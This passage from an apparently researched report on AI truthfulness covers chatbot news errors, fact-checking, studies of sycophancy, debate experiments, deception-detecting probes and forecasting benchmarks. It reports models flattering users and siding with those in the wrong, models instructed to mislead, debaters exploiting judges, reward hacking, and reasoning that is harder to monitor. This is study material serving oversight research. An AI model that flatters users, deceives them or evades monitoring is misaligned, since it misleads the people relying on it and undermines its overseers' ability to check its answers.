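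Small changes in the order of events can be just as serious. ChatGPT told the BBC that the police had reopened a murder investigation after a court cleared the man convicted of the murder. According to the BBC article it cited, the new investigation had begun while his appeal was still under way. The BBC journalist who graded the answer thought it was unfair to the police and said it would have led to a complaint if the BBC had published it.

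Chatbots seem more useful to journalists for finding sources than as a substitute for those sources. Mike Caulfield, an expert on digital literacy at the University of Washington, told NPR that a chatbot had found and summarised a rebuttal that existed only in Turkish. A reporter could then have the original translated and contact its author. Caulfield also recommends asking the chatbot to look at the evidence again, because the second answer is usually better. Reporters still need to open the links, though. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited sources did not support about one in nine claims in Google's AI summaries.

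### Correcting false claims

Some people now ask chatbots to check posts they see on social media. The Star's *Hey chatbot, is this true?* (2025) describes how users did this during that year's four-day conflict between India and Pakistan and received more falsehoods in reply. Social media companies had been cutting back on human fact-checkers, so users had fewer other places to ask. On X, users can ask Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company, by mentioning it in a reply.

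Grok's answers on X are public, so people who know better can object to its mistakes. But the mistakes also reach everyone reading the discussion, who may take them as neutral verdicts. In Forum AI's audit, Grok made a factual error in nearly 52 per cent of its answers about elections, the highest rate of the four chatbots. Citations may not help readers notice the errors. Forum AI says the answers with the most impressive-looking citations were the most likely to contain errors.

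Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake images and false claims that its staff were investigating, both before and after it published its fact checks. Several models gave false information both times. The earlier mistakes are easier to excuse, because the chatbots had to assess the evidence without a published verdict. Once a fact check is online, a chatbot with web search should be able to find it, so repeating the false claim looks much more like a negligent falsehood in the sense Evans and colleagues proposed.

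Speed matters because AI also produces many of the fakes. According to Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026), false content made with AI accounts for nearly a quarter of what the charity checks. A human fact-checker may need hours to trace one picture, and by then many people have seen it. A truthful system could answer sooner, but only if it could assess new evidence without relying on someone else's verdict.

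Published fact checks still help the AI systems that might replace them. Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and other researchers found that adding fact-checking articles to a model's training data may greatly improve its answers. One human-written article can therefore correct answers in a very large number of later conversations. But Full Fact (2025) warned that many fact-checking organisations may not survive. If they closed, chatbots would have fewer corrections to learn from.

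On Community Notes, X's correction system, a bot's draft appears only if human readers approve it. This should block many false or partisan claims that Grok could have posted immediately as replies. It also slows correction, because a note has to wait for enough ratings however quickly the bot writes it. And good ratings don't guarantee accuracy. In the conspiracy experiments described earlier, people rated the misleading chatbot's arguments as stronger than the accurate one's.

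People with the least trustworthy media may have the most reason to ask a chatbot for a second opinion. In the Reuters Institute survey, using chatbots to check sources was especially common in places with little press freedom, such as Hong Kong and Turkey. But the *Nature* research found that models give more favourable answers about governments in the languages of countries where the media are less free. In those places, someone who asks a chatbot to check state media may get an answer that the same state media have shaped. Asking in another language might help people who know one.

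### Paying for the reporting

A chatbot can give an earthquake's death toll only because somebody counted the dead and somebody else reported the number. News publishers pay for reporting largely through advertising and subscriptions, and both depend on people visiting their sites. A reader who gets a good enough answer from the chatbot has no need to visit.

The Reuters Institute found that 4 per cent of people always or often click through from a chatbot to the original source, compared with 19 per cent for search engines. These figures exaggerate the difference because they cover everyone surveyed, including the majority who don't use chatbots for news. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that only one in four users say they click on ChatGPT's links. Perplexity told NewsGuard that users should check its answers against the cited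 sources, but most users of these products apparently don't.

Some publishers have already lost visitors. The EBU report cites the Financial Times as saying that traffic from search had fallen by 25 to 30 per cent. If a newspaper gets 40 per cent of its visits from search and loses 30 per cent of those, it loses 12 per cent overall. AI answers may not be the only cause, since people have also been moving to social media and video. Press Gazette's *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* reports Ofcom's estimate that British adults spend 72 minutes a day on news, only 8 of them on publishers' websites.

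Publishers can also lose readers' trust when chatbots make mistakes. In BBC research, 42 per cent of adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its reporting contained errors. A French answer from Gemini cited a comedy programme on Radio France as evidence that Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. A listener who believed the chatbot might have blamed the broadcaster for presenting a joke as news.

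The EBU wants publishers to control whether and how AI companies use their articles, and every AI answer based on those articles to link to them prominently. AI companies would then need permission, which publishers could sell. In July 2026, the EBU also called for enforceable rules on the accuracy of AI-generated news, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). AI companies also have an interest in keeping publishers in business. A survey described in Reeves's *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (2026) suggests that people trust AI answers only as much as the news organisations those answers cite. But each company benefits from the reporting whether or not it helps pay for it, so each may leave the others to pay.

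More truthful AI could make the shortage of money worse. People who know a chatbot is often wrong have a reason to open its links, and they would lose that reason if its answers became reliable. Accurate attribution would protect publishers' reputations, but it wouldn't bring back visits to their websites. If local newspapers closed as a result, chatbots would have fewer reports to draw on, and more places would be like Taiwan, where propaganda fills gaps in independent reporting.

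## Would people choose truthful systems and rely on them well?

People benefit from a truthful AI system only if they use it, believe it when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they hoped for in AI. But when people talk to both chatbots that flatter them and chatbots that don't, they often prefer the ones that do.

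### The appeal of agreement

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 language models side with their users. Some of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. In 2,000 cases where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time on average. Across all the questions, the models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did.

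The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real dispute from their own lives with a chatbot that either supported or criticised them. Those with the supportive chatbot rated its answers 9 per cent higher and said they were 13 per cent more likely to use it again. They also felt about 25 per cent more "in the right" and were about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or make amends.

This comparison probably exaggerates the appeal of flattery. According to the 2025 preprint, the critical chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Someone could dislike that without wanting to be flattered. The researchers acknowledge that they had no neutral chatbot, and say that people often took neutral replies as agreement.

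In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked 500 people to describe a personal problem and discuss it briefly with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, without telling them which was which. All three chatbots had the same instructions about tone. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6 per cent chose the flattering one, compared with about a third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than people who chose the other chatbots to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

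Naveed and Fain gave one model different instructions and measured both its accuracy and how much people trusted it. In the accuracy test, simulated users repeatedly pushed the model towards wrong answers to factual questions. It finished with the right answer 81.9 per cent of the time when told to put accuracy before agreement, 59.6 per cent with no special instructions and 8.7 per cent when told to flatter. Yet when 200 people discussed policy questions with these versions, their average trust rating was 3.73 out of 5 for the accuracy-first version and 4.26 for the one with no special instructions.

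These people were discussing matters of opinion, such as a four-day working week, so they were not rejecting correct answers. The accuracy-first version may also have been less tactful. It did make some people less sure of themselves, with confidence falling in 13.9 per cent of its discussions, compared with 3.6 per cent for the ordinary version.

### How much flattery people want

People don't seem to want endless flattery. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 people made decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger. Some first talked to an ordinary chatbot and others to a more sycophantic one. Those who used the more sycophantic one found it less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it again. Naveed and Fain also found that extra flattery did not raise a chatbot's ratings. Users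 may already be getting about as much agreement as they like.

The ordinary chatbot in this experiment was also fairly sycophantic, giving 63 per cent more arguments for what the person was already inclined to do than against it. Even so, talking to it moved people away from their first inclination on average, and slightly improved their accuracy on tasks with a right answer. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82 per cent had expected the opposite effect. The likely explanation is that the chatbot also gave enough useful information to outweigh its flattery.

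### Competing for users

Users know right away whether a conversation was pleasant, but they may never find out whether the advice was accurate. So a company that competes for high ratings and return visits could produce another model that flatters users, like the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites work by Sharma and colleagues in which users gave higher ratings to conversations that risked leaving them with false beliefs, or leading them to act against their own values, than to conversations with a baseline helpful assistant. People in the conspiracy experiments also rated the misleading chatbot above the accurate one.

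Cheng and colleagues doubt that market forces alone will fix sycophancy, and suggest that regulators require tests for it before models are released. But competition may not be making it worse. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other models and found no clear trend towards more sycophancy over time.

Flattery also makes praise less informative. Suppose half of all business plans are sound, and a chatbot praises every sound plan and 80 per cent of the unsound ones. Its praise raises the chance that a plan is sound from 50 to only 56 per cent. If it praised just 10 per cent of the unsound plans, the chance would rise to 91 per cent. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who found ChatGPT's feedback meaningless because it would support any position, though others valued the support.

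Professionals have a stronger reason to pay for accuracy, because they bear the consequences of mistakes. In the earlier example, a researcher saved 400 minutes per literature review when the error rate fell from 5 to 1 per cent. If her time is worth $60 an hour, the more accurate system is worth up to $400 more to her for each review. Her employer can also test rival systems on questions it already knows the answers to. This demand could fund truthful systems that the public also uses.

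Truthful systems might not reach the public. A company could sell a careful system to law firms and a more agreeable one to everyone else. Someone who falls out with her sister on a chatbot's advice may never learn that the advice was bad, and so may have no reason to switch.

### Believing the right answers

Even people who choose a truthful system can rely on it badly. The table shows what three users would get from a system that gives 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones.

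| User | Right answers believed | Wrong answers believed |
|---|---|---|
| Believes everything | 90 | 10 |
| Believes half the answers at random | 45 | 5 |
| Doubts the right ones in most cases | 85 | 2 |

The second user believes fewer falsehoods than the first, but only by giving up half of the truth. The third has learnt to tell good answers from bad. Asking people how much they trust AI won't show which kind of user they are. Cheng and colleagues gave people the same advice but told some that it came from a person and others that it came from AI. People trusted the "AI" advice less, but it influenced them just as much. Users of the Ada symptom checker, by contrast, often kept a wrong answer when the app gave them the right one.

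A system could help people judge its answers by saying how sure it is, but current models tend to be overconfident, according to *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a paper from Google DeepMind. The paper also cites research by Bansal and colleagues on how people may ignore a complex explanation or trust the system more simply because it gave one. When a system cites sources, few people open the links. The paper suggests marking statements visually, so that a scientific consensus looks different from a claim based on a few blogs, but it doesn't test the idea.

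A short warning can make people harder to persuade. Reed Orchinik and David Rand tested one in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (September 2026). Across two experiments, 3,208 Americans talked to a chatbot that was trying to change their political views. Some first read a warning that chatbots can have instructions to persuade and may present only one side. The warning roughly halved how much their views changed. Telling people which side the chatbot would argue for gave no clear extra protection. People's general trust in AI did not fall significantly.

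Every chatbot in these experiments was trying to persuade, so the results can't show whether the warning would also make people ignore accurate information. Suppose 80 of every 100 conversations move someone 10 points towards the truth and the other 20 move someone 10 points away from it, for an average gain of 6 points. A warning that halved only the misleading effect would raise the gain to 7 points, but one that halved both effects would lower it to 3. Orchinik and Rand studied political attitudes rather than factual beliefs, and their paper had not yet been peer reviewed.

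### Losing skills and losing variety

People who rely on a truthful system may get worse at checking it. Suppose 5 per cent of the claims in a system's review are wrong and a researcher catches four-fifths of the errors, leaving 1 false claim in every 100. A better system gets only 1 per cent of claims wrong, but after years of relying on it she catches just a fifth of the errors. She is still slightly better off, with 0.8 false claims in every 100. But if the system's error rate returns to 5 per cent, she will miss 4 false claims in every 100.

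There is little direct evidence that this happens. The DeepMind paper cites two studies that support the worry, but says the loss of skill may take years to appear. It also suggests that people may become less curious if AI systems solve problems before anyone has put them into words. The experiment with fact-checking chatbots described earlier found only weak signs that people had become worse at spotting falsehoods.

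Relying on AI may also make people less likely to hear other opinions. In a three-week study of 1,364 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that people who used a flattering chatbot became nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than people who used a neutral chatbot (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7). But they spent no less time with other people, and their intellectual humility was about the same.

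In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people who had leaned in opposite directions made more similar choices after talking to the ordinary chatbot, which may be a different kind of narrowing. This happened even on questions of preference, where a society might want to keep its differences. On questions with a right answer, it may simply mean that more people found it. People also felt more confident that they had chosen well, so they may have learnt something useful. The experiment did not measure the range of reasons they considered or questions they asked.

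The DeepMind paper predicts that AI could reduce that range as well. When an assistant always goes straight to an answer, people miss things they would have found by chance while searching. A personalised assistant may also hide views that its user would find unfamiliar or upsetting.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

A mistake in a system that everyone trusts can do more damage than many separate human mistakes. Suppose 101 people vote on a factual question, and each has an independent 60 per cent chance of being right. The majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. If they all instead follow one AI system that is right 90 per cent of the time, each person is much more likely to be right, but the majority is right only 90 per cent of the time, because everyone repeats the system's mistakes.

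The example exaggerates the difference, because real people read the same newspapers and repeat the same myths, so their errors aren't independent either. But people often look at a question again because they disagree about it. If a patient's second doctor consults the same system as the first, the second opinion may only repeat any mistake in the first.

Errors can also spread from one AI system to another. In an example from the DeepMind paper, an AI system finds a made-up story on social media about a company's collapse and reports it as news, and other systems then repeat the report. But once someone notices a shared error, the developer can correct it for everyone at once.

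### Getting the right tools into use

Forethought expects that getting people to trust and use AI tools for finding out what is true will become a bigger obstacle than building them. Two years ago, the main limit on these tools was the quality of the models. Now it is more often that nobody has put in the work to build them. As AI takes over more of the research and programming, anyone with enough computing power could build strong tools quickly, but it would still be hard to tell which tools were good and to get people to trust the right ones.

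Some tools can earn trust more easily than others. A forecasting service can publish its predictions and let people see how many came true. A service that identifies misinformation has no such simple record, and Forethought's main worry about these services is the trust lock-in described earlier. Building a good one currently takes editorial judgement, which Forethought thinks responsible organisations are more likely to have, but automation would reduce their advantage.

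Forethought therefore recommends getting good early versions into use even if they are imperfect. It would prefer them to be developed by organisations that don't depend on keeping users engaged or gaining political influence. Smaller organisations could publish tests of other people's tools, which may cost less than building their own. The prediction depends on AI automating much of this work, which may happen more slowly than Forethought expects. But the sycophancy experiments support Forethought's concern about trust, since people often preferred a chatbot for reasons other than accuracy.

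### Google DeepMind's conditions for trust

The DeepMind paper, from March 2026, sets out what would make AI systems trustworthy as sources of knowledge.

| Condition | What it would involve |
|---|---|
| Competence | Passing tests supervised by experts, and keeping related facts up to date as the world changes |
| Falsifiability | Showing the evidence for a claim and saying what would prove it wrong |
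| Good intellectual habits | Avoiding false statements, admitting ignorance and changing position when the evidence does |
| Respect for people's goals | Helping users reason for themselves, and protecting the knowledge a society shares |
| Supporting institutions | Secure records of where claims came from, collections of knowledge that people have checked, and public limits on acceptable error |

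For instance, a system that learns there is a new pope should also update what it says about the Church's views. Falsifiability is harder to achieve because the reasoning a model writes out may not be how it reached its answer. Records of who produced each claim could also help governments spy on people. The paper proposes these conditions but doesn't test whether people would trust a system that met them, or whether the system would deserve that trust.

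People might not like such a system. If a student asks it to turn her notes into an essay, it might instead ask her what she thinks of the structure. That could help her learn, but the paper admits that users may find this unhelpful or pedantic. It suggests that systems add wider context by default but leave users in control. However, most people who could choose their chatbot in Ibrahim's experiment picked the flattering one, so a good default would mainly help those who never change their settings.

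## How can truthfulness be checked when people cannot judge the answer?

Evans and colleagues compare people who examine a very advanced AI system to a hunter-gatherer who hears that our galaxy contains hundreds of billions of stars. The claim is true, but he has no telescope and no theory of what a star is. He will learn no astronomy if he rejects whatever he can't confirm, but if he accepts everything, whoever told him can lie to him freely.

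In 2021, judging answers that people couldn't check was mostly a problem for the future, because a group of human experts with enough time could outdo AI on almost any question. Mathematicians reading OpenAI's manuscripts already face this problem. They can at least ask for a formal proof, but claims about the physical world don't have one. Suppose an AI system advises a government that a new canister will keep nuclear waste sealed for 10,000 years. The minister can't check the chemistry, the experts may disagree, and nobody alive today will see the result. Yet developers train and test AI systems largely on human judgement, so a false answer that convinces the graders scores as well as a true one.

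### Asking follow-up questions

The minister may still be able to ask a follow-up question that has a clear answer, which is the idea behind truthfulness amplification. Evans and colleagues imagine a firm of "AI Auditors" that investigates conversations and publishes its verdicts. Once the firm has a long public record, a user can ask the system whether the auditors would judge the last few minutes of conversation misleading. If the system had mentioned only the favourable corrosion tests, answering "no" would be a plain falsehood of the kind examiners can recognise.

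Follow-up questions can also expose honest mistakes. Suppose three lines of evidence bear on whether the canister will leak, and the system has an independent 80 per cent chance of reading each one correctly. Its three answers will agree 52 per cent of the time, and when they agree, they will be right about 98 per cent of the time. But if all three depend on the same wrong figure for the corrosion rate, their agreement is much weaker evidence that they are right.

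The 2021 paper suggests that evaluators automate this questioning. After any false answer, a program would ask related questions and check whether the system changed its answer or told more falsehoods to defend it. Developers might be able to promise that a system will never lie to cover up a mistake, even though they can't promise that it will never make one.

All of this assumes that the system is already fairly truthful. In one part of an experiment reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), a judge questioned a single model assigned to defend one of two answers, whether right or wrong. Human judges chose the correct answer 51 per cent of the time before the questioning and 49 per cent afterwards. The experiment differed from amplification because the model was instructed to persuade and the judges didn't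 have to ask about deception. But it suggests that questioning an untruthful adviser may achieve very little.

### Debate before a judge

Someone who can't question an expert effectively might do better by listening to a second expert who disagrees. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed training AI systems this way:

1. Two copies of a model receive opposite answers to defend.
2. They argue over several rounds, and each can reply to what the other has said.
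3. A judge who knows less than they do decides which answer is right.
4. The winner receives the reward.

The proposal rests on the hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. If one copy claims the canister won't corrode, the other can point to bacteria in the groundwater that attack copper. The minister then has to judge one point instead of the whole design.

Carro and colleagues tested debate on scientific and technical subjects that few people know much about, such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each had three turns of up to 100 words. People chose between two statements before and after the debate.

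| What the human judges did | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Heard a single adviser | 51% | 49% |
| Read a debate | 41% | 58% |
| Read a debate, then voted in groups, with confident people's votes counting for more | 46% | 65% |
| Read a debate, then answered a different question on the same subject | 51% | 58% |

The gain from debate was statistically significant, but those who read a debate happened to start well below 50 per cent, so they had more room to improve than those who heard a single adviser. The percentages also imply that the debate group had only about 90 people, few enough that its final score of 58 per cent could easily come from guessing. The higher score for weighted voting comes from a reanalysis of answers the researchers had already collected. Letting judges discuss the debate afterwards made almost no difference.

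Judges' confidence helped predict whether they were right. In the pooled results, judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for all judges. But judges were this confident in only 28 per cent of judgements, so a government that acted only on those judgements would leave most questions unsettled.

Training a model takes so many judgements that developers would probably want AI judges, but debate worked less reliably with them. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 per cent (a drop that could be due to chance), and the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72 to 48 per cent. Adding more judges didn't help when they were copies of the same model. In panels of seven copies, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5 per cent of the time,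 but switched from a wrong answer to the right one only 8.6 per cent of the time. In panels that mixed different models, they gave up a right answer 11.1 per cent of the time and switched from a wrong answer to the right one 27.8 per cent of the time. This fits Catalini and colleagues' warning about AI checkers with the same blind spots. However, the researchers had instructed some of these judges to hold false beliefs, so the figures may not apply to ordinary use.

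Earlier experiments, which Carro and colleagues review, also had mixed results. Debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Without that advantage, it didn't consistently beat a judge answering alone. Debate has shown some promise as a training method. One 2026 experiment found that it reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the developer wanted. In another, it improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learnt to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

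### Looking for disbelief inside the model

With a lie detector, the minister would not have to follow the argument. The most common attempt at one uses probes, the classifiers described earlier that read a model's internal activity. A researcher collects honest statements and lies from a model, records the model's internal activity for each, and trains the probe to tell them apart. The probe then scores new statements, including ones whose truth nobody knows.

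One design also asks the model "Did you lie?" after each answer. The probe reads the model's internal activity as it replies, on the theory that a lie is easier to detect when the model has just processed a question about it. The method need not depend on whether the model answers yes or no.

Probes can be very accurate under good conditions. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested them on Google's Gemma 3 models. Probes with ordinary training were fragile, but those trained on examples in varied styles worked well even on new styles. Given a random deceptive output and a random honest one, they scored the deceptive one higher about 98 times in 100.

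Lie detectors seem to fail more when the type of lie changes than when the style does. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that detectors often fail when researchers apply them to a different type of lie, and cites work in which probes confused lying with negation. A probe like that might flag "the canister will not leak" because of the word "not". Researchers also usually obtain examples of lies by asking models for them, and a model that lies on request may be doing something more like acting. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight probes on models playing characters who deny facts, and reports "role-play failures".

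*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) discusses what would have to be true inside a model for detection to work. Detection would be easiest if a single feature became active whenever the model deceived someone. At the other extreme, the paper describes a model that is just an enormous table of stored replies. Some replies might look like strategic deception, but the model would look up true and false replies in the same way, so a probe would have no internal difference to detect. Real models are not lookup tables, but nobody knows how close they are to the easiest case.

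Even a perfect lie detector would test honesty rather than truthfulness, as Evans and colleagues acknowledge. If the system miscalculated the corrosion rate and faithfully reported its result, the detector would not flag the error. It would catch only the kind of failure that the MASK benchmark measures, in which a model's statement contradicts its own beliefs.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and a person or another AI system can check it for signs of deception. But in September 2026, OpenAI reported that its newest model's written reasoning had become harder to monitor.

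### Scoring forecasts

Forecasts avoid the need for a judge who knows better. When a system predicts an election, nobody knows the answer, and a few weeks later everybody does. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. Suppose a system gives each of ten events a probability of 0.7, and seven of them happen. Its forecasts are off by 0.3 for those seven and by 0.7 for the other three, so its score, the average squared error, is (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21.

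| Forecast for every event | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 |
| 0.99 | 0.294 |

The confident system scores worse than one that gives 50 per cent every time, although it favoured the correct outcome in seven of the ten events. The three wrong forecasts it made with near certainty account for almost all of its score.

The Brier score also rewards honesty without anyone having to read the system's beliefs, as *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) explains. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability q but reports p, the score it should expect is

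(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first part is zero only if the system reports the probability it believes, and the second part doesn't depend on the report. A system that believes the probability is 0.7 but reports 0.9 to sound impressive worsens its expected score by 0.04.

But a good score doesn't prove that the probabilities are right. Suppose nine out of ten events of a certain kind occur. A system that gives a probability of 0.9 each time scores 0.09, and one that gives 0.99 scores 0.098, which is almost as good. Yet someone relying on the second system would expect one failure in a hundred and get ten. If the forecasts were about canisters, that difference would matter more than the difference in scores. So testers also need to check calibration directly.

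Testers can check predictions without waiting for the future by choosing a past date, giving the system only information published before it, and asking about something that has since happened. One question in the benchmark, dated 1 July 2026, is whether the first estimate of Britain's economic growth in the second quarter would exceed the 0.6 per cent first published for the previous quarter. The official figure came out on 13 August. The risk is that later information gets into the test, through a web page or the model's training, and the system repeats the answer instead of predicting it.

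### AI forecasters and human experts

AI forecasting has improved quickly. In 2024, the best language model had a Brier score of 0.122 on ForecastBench, a standard test, while the general public scored 0.121 and superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting competitions, scored 0.096 (*Foresight Arena*, 2026). Lower scores are better. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on this test, meaning that it could no longer find a statistically significant difference between them. De Neufville works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company, but had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

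In September, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hundreds of entrants competed on Metaculus, a website where people and bots forecast public events. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems also came second and fifth.

Metaculus also compares a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' average score per question relative to the professionals, where zero means a tie.

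| Season | Bots' score relative to professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The professionals were slightly ahead last summer, but chance alone could easily produce a gap that small (p = 0.935). That doesn't prove the teams were equally good. Individual professionals took the top four places on the combined leaderboard and six of the top ten, down from nine the season before.

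The average bot was much worse than the best. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, so a user who picked one at random would probably get a far weaker forecaster than the headlines suggest. The strongest systems mostly come from specialist companies that combine several language models and give them extra data. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, an essay from November based on conversations with researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind these systems.

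A record like this could help a government decide how much to trust a system's predictions about next year's corrosion measurements, but it would be less useful for judging predictions about the next 10,000 years.

### From questions people can check to questions they can't

Researchers have to test all of these methods on questions with known answers, because otherwise nobody could tell whether the methods worked. In the debate experiment, the researchers knew the answers even though the judges didn't, but nobody knows the answer in the canister case. The value of a good test result therefore depends on whether a system that is truthful when people can check its answers is also truthful when they can't.

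Training an AI to be truthful on questions people can judge may not make it truthful on questions they can't. If graders make no mistakes on the training questions, a system that reports what is true and one that reports whatever the graders will believe give the same answers. They earn the same rewards, so training can't favour the truthful one. Their answers differ only on questions too hard for the graders, and Evans and colleagues thought it very unclear whether truthfulness would carry over to those.

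Some research on probes is encouraging. Ying and colleagues' probes mostly worked on new subjects, and Kumar's worked on new styles. If a model represents truth in much the same way across subjects, a probe trained on textbook chemistry might also work for chemistry that no human understands. But Ying's probes failed on falsehoods told to please the user, which is roughly what the second system would produce.

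AI forecasting skill has failed to carry over even between questions that look very similar. About a year before the Astral Codex Ten essay, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions. They might predict an election well, but do badly when asked how a particular result would change the chance of a stock market crash. The experts in the essay expected gradual improvement, but still thought AI was worse than superforecasters at such questions.

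Policy decisions usually require predicting what an action would cause, which is harder still. For example, a bad economy may help the opposition win an election and then continue into the next year. A forecaster could correctly predict that the economy will be weak if the opposition wins, even if the victory does nothing to weaken it. An AI system could try to separate causation from correlation by also forecasting every combination of other relevant facts. Ten yes-or-no facts give 1,024 combinations, too many for a person but not for a computer. At least one company does something similar, but no studies have tested how well it works.

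According to the essay, leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI's progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical questions, that year. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof soon afterwards. This miss alone proves little, since an event with a 5 per cent chance should happen one time in twenty, and the yearly underestimates may all share a single cause. But a forecaster with an excellent record on elections and economic figures might still be unreliable on the subject where its user most needs help.

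The Forecasting Research Institute is trying to measure some of these gaps with Freeciv, a computer game about building a civilisation. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to see directly what the decision caused. They can then compare how well AI systems answer ordinary, conditional and causal questions about the same game. The results will apply to real policy only if these kinds of question differ in similar ways in the game and in the world.

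Evans and colleagues describe a way to extend human judgement gradually. A person uses many copies of one AI system to help evaluate a slightly better system, then uses copies of that system to help evaluate its successor. How far this can go may depend on how much better each system is than the last. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites research that compared four games in which a weaker AI system supervised a stronger one. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but in every game the supervisor succeeded less often as the other system grew stronger. Any falsehood that the first supervisor missed could also pass down the chain, because each new system would learn from the judgements of the one before.

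## Who decides what counts as true?

Suppose the woman with the insurer's chatbot asks whether her policy covers her operation, whether the operation works better than physiotherapy, and whether insurers should have to pay for it. Anyone can answer the first question by reading the policy. But well-informed surgeons disagree about whether the operation works better, because trials have given conflicting results. Even if the trials agreed, people would still argue about whether insurers should have to pay, because that depends on how much other customers owe to someone in pain.

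| Question | Kind of question | A truthful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does my policy cover the operation? | Settled fact | "Yes", with the page that says so |
| Does it work better than physiotherapy? | Open empirical question | What the trials found, why experts disagree and how uncertain the result is |
| Should insurers have to pay for it? | Dispute about values | The costs, the benefits and the main positions, with no verdict presented as fact |

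Evans and colleagues treat a question as settled if the vast majority of people who investigate it thoroughly agree on the answer. Political controversy alone doesn't make a question open. Powerful groups dispute evolution, but the evidence for it is clear, whereas the effect of minimum wages on employment is both politically charged and uncertain.

Somebody still has to decide which questions are settled and which depend on value judgements. The insurer would save money if everyone considered it settled that the operation doesn't work. It could also present a value judgement as a fact. For example, "The operation isn't medically necessary" sounds like a medical finding, but it depends partly on how much pain a patient should have to put up with.

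### Certifiers and adjudicators

The 2021 paper proposes two kinds of institution. Certifiers would test AI systems before release and decide whether they were truthful enough. After release, adjudicators would rule on particular statements that people challenged. Either could be a government agency, an industry body or a decentralised group of volunteers like Wikipedia's editors.

Suppose the chatbot tells the woman, "The operation works no better than physiotherapy," and she challenges this. The details would vary, but the dispute might go as follows:

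1. The certifier confirms that the insurer is using the same version of the chatbot that passed its tests.
2. The insurer hands over a record of the conversation and the information the chatbot had at the time.
3. The adjudicator hears evidence from both sides and decides whether the statement was too likely to be false, given how confidently the chatbot worded it.
4. The adjudicator considers whether comparable systems would have mentioned the conflicting trials. If nearly all of them would have, the statement was a negligent falsehood.
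5. The adjudicator publishes its reasons and sets a penalty that depends on how serious the falsehood was. If new trials come out, it can change its ruling.

The adjudicator can rule that the evidence didn't justify such a confident answer without deciding whether the operation works. The chatbot would have avoided this ruling if it had said that most of the trials it found showed no advantage but some surgeons disagreed. This approach makes open questions much easier to handle, though the adjudicator must still judge whether the evidence really conflicts.

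Both institutions would miss some falsehoods. An insurer could get one chatbot certified and secretly use another. An adjudicator sees only the statements that people challenge, and someone who believes a false answer has no reason to challenge it. Evans and colleagues therefore suggest that other organisations test systems already in use and publish the falsehoods they find, much as the news audits do. Adjudicators also need records of what chatbots said, including, in this case, a conversation about the woman's health.

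Certification could be voluntary, with companies using their certificates to attract customers. An app store could require it for every chatbot it sells, or a government could require it across a whole industry. A broader rule would let people trust more systems without looking for a certificate, but it would do more damage if the standard were bad.

### Capture and frozen opinion

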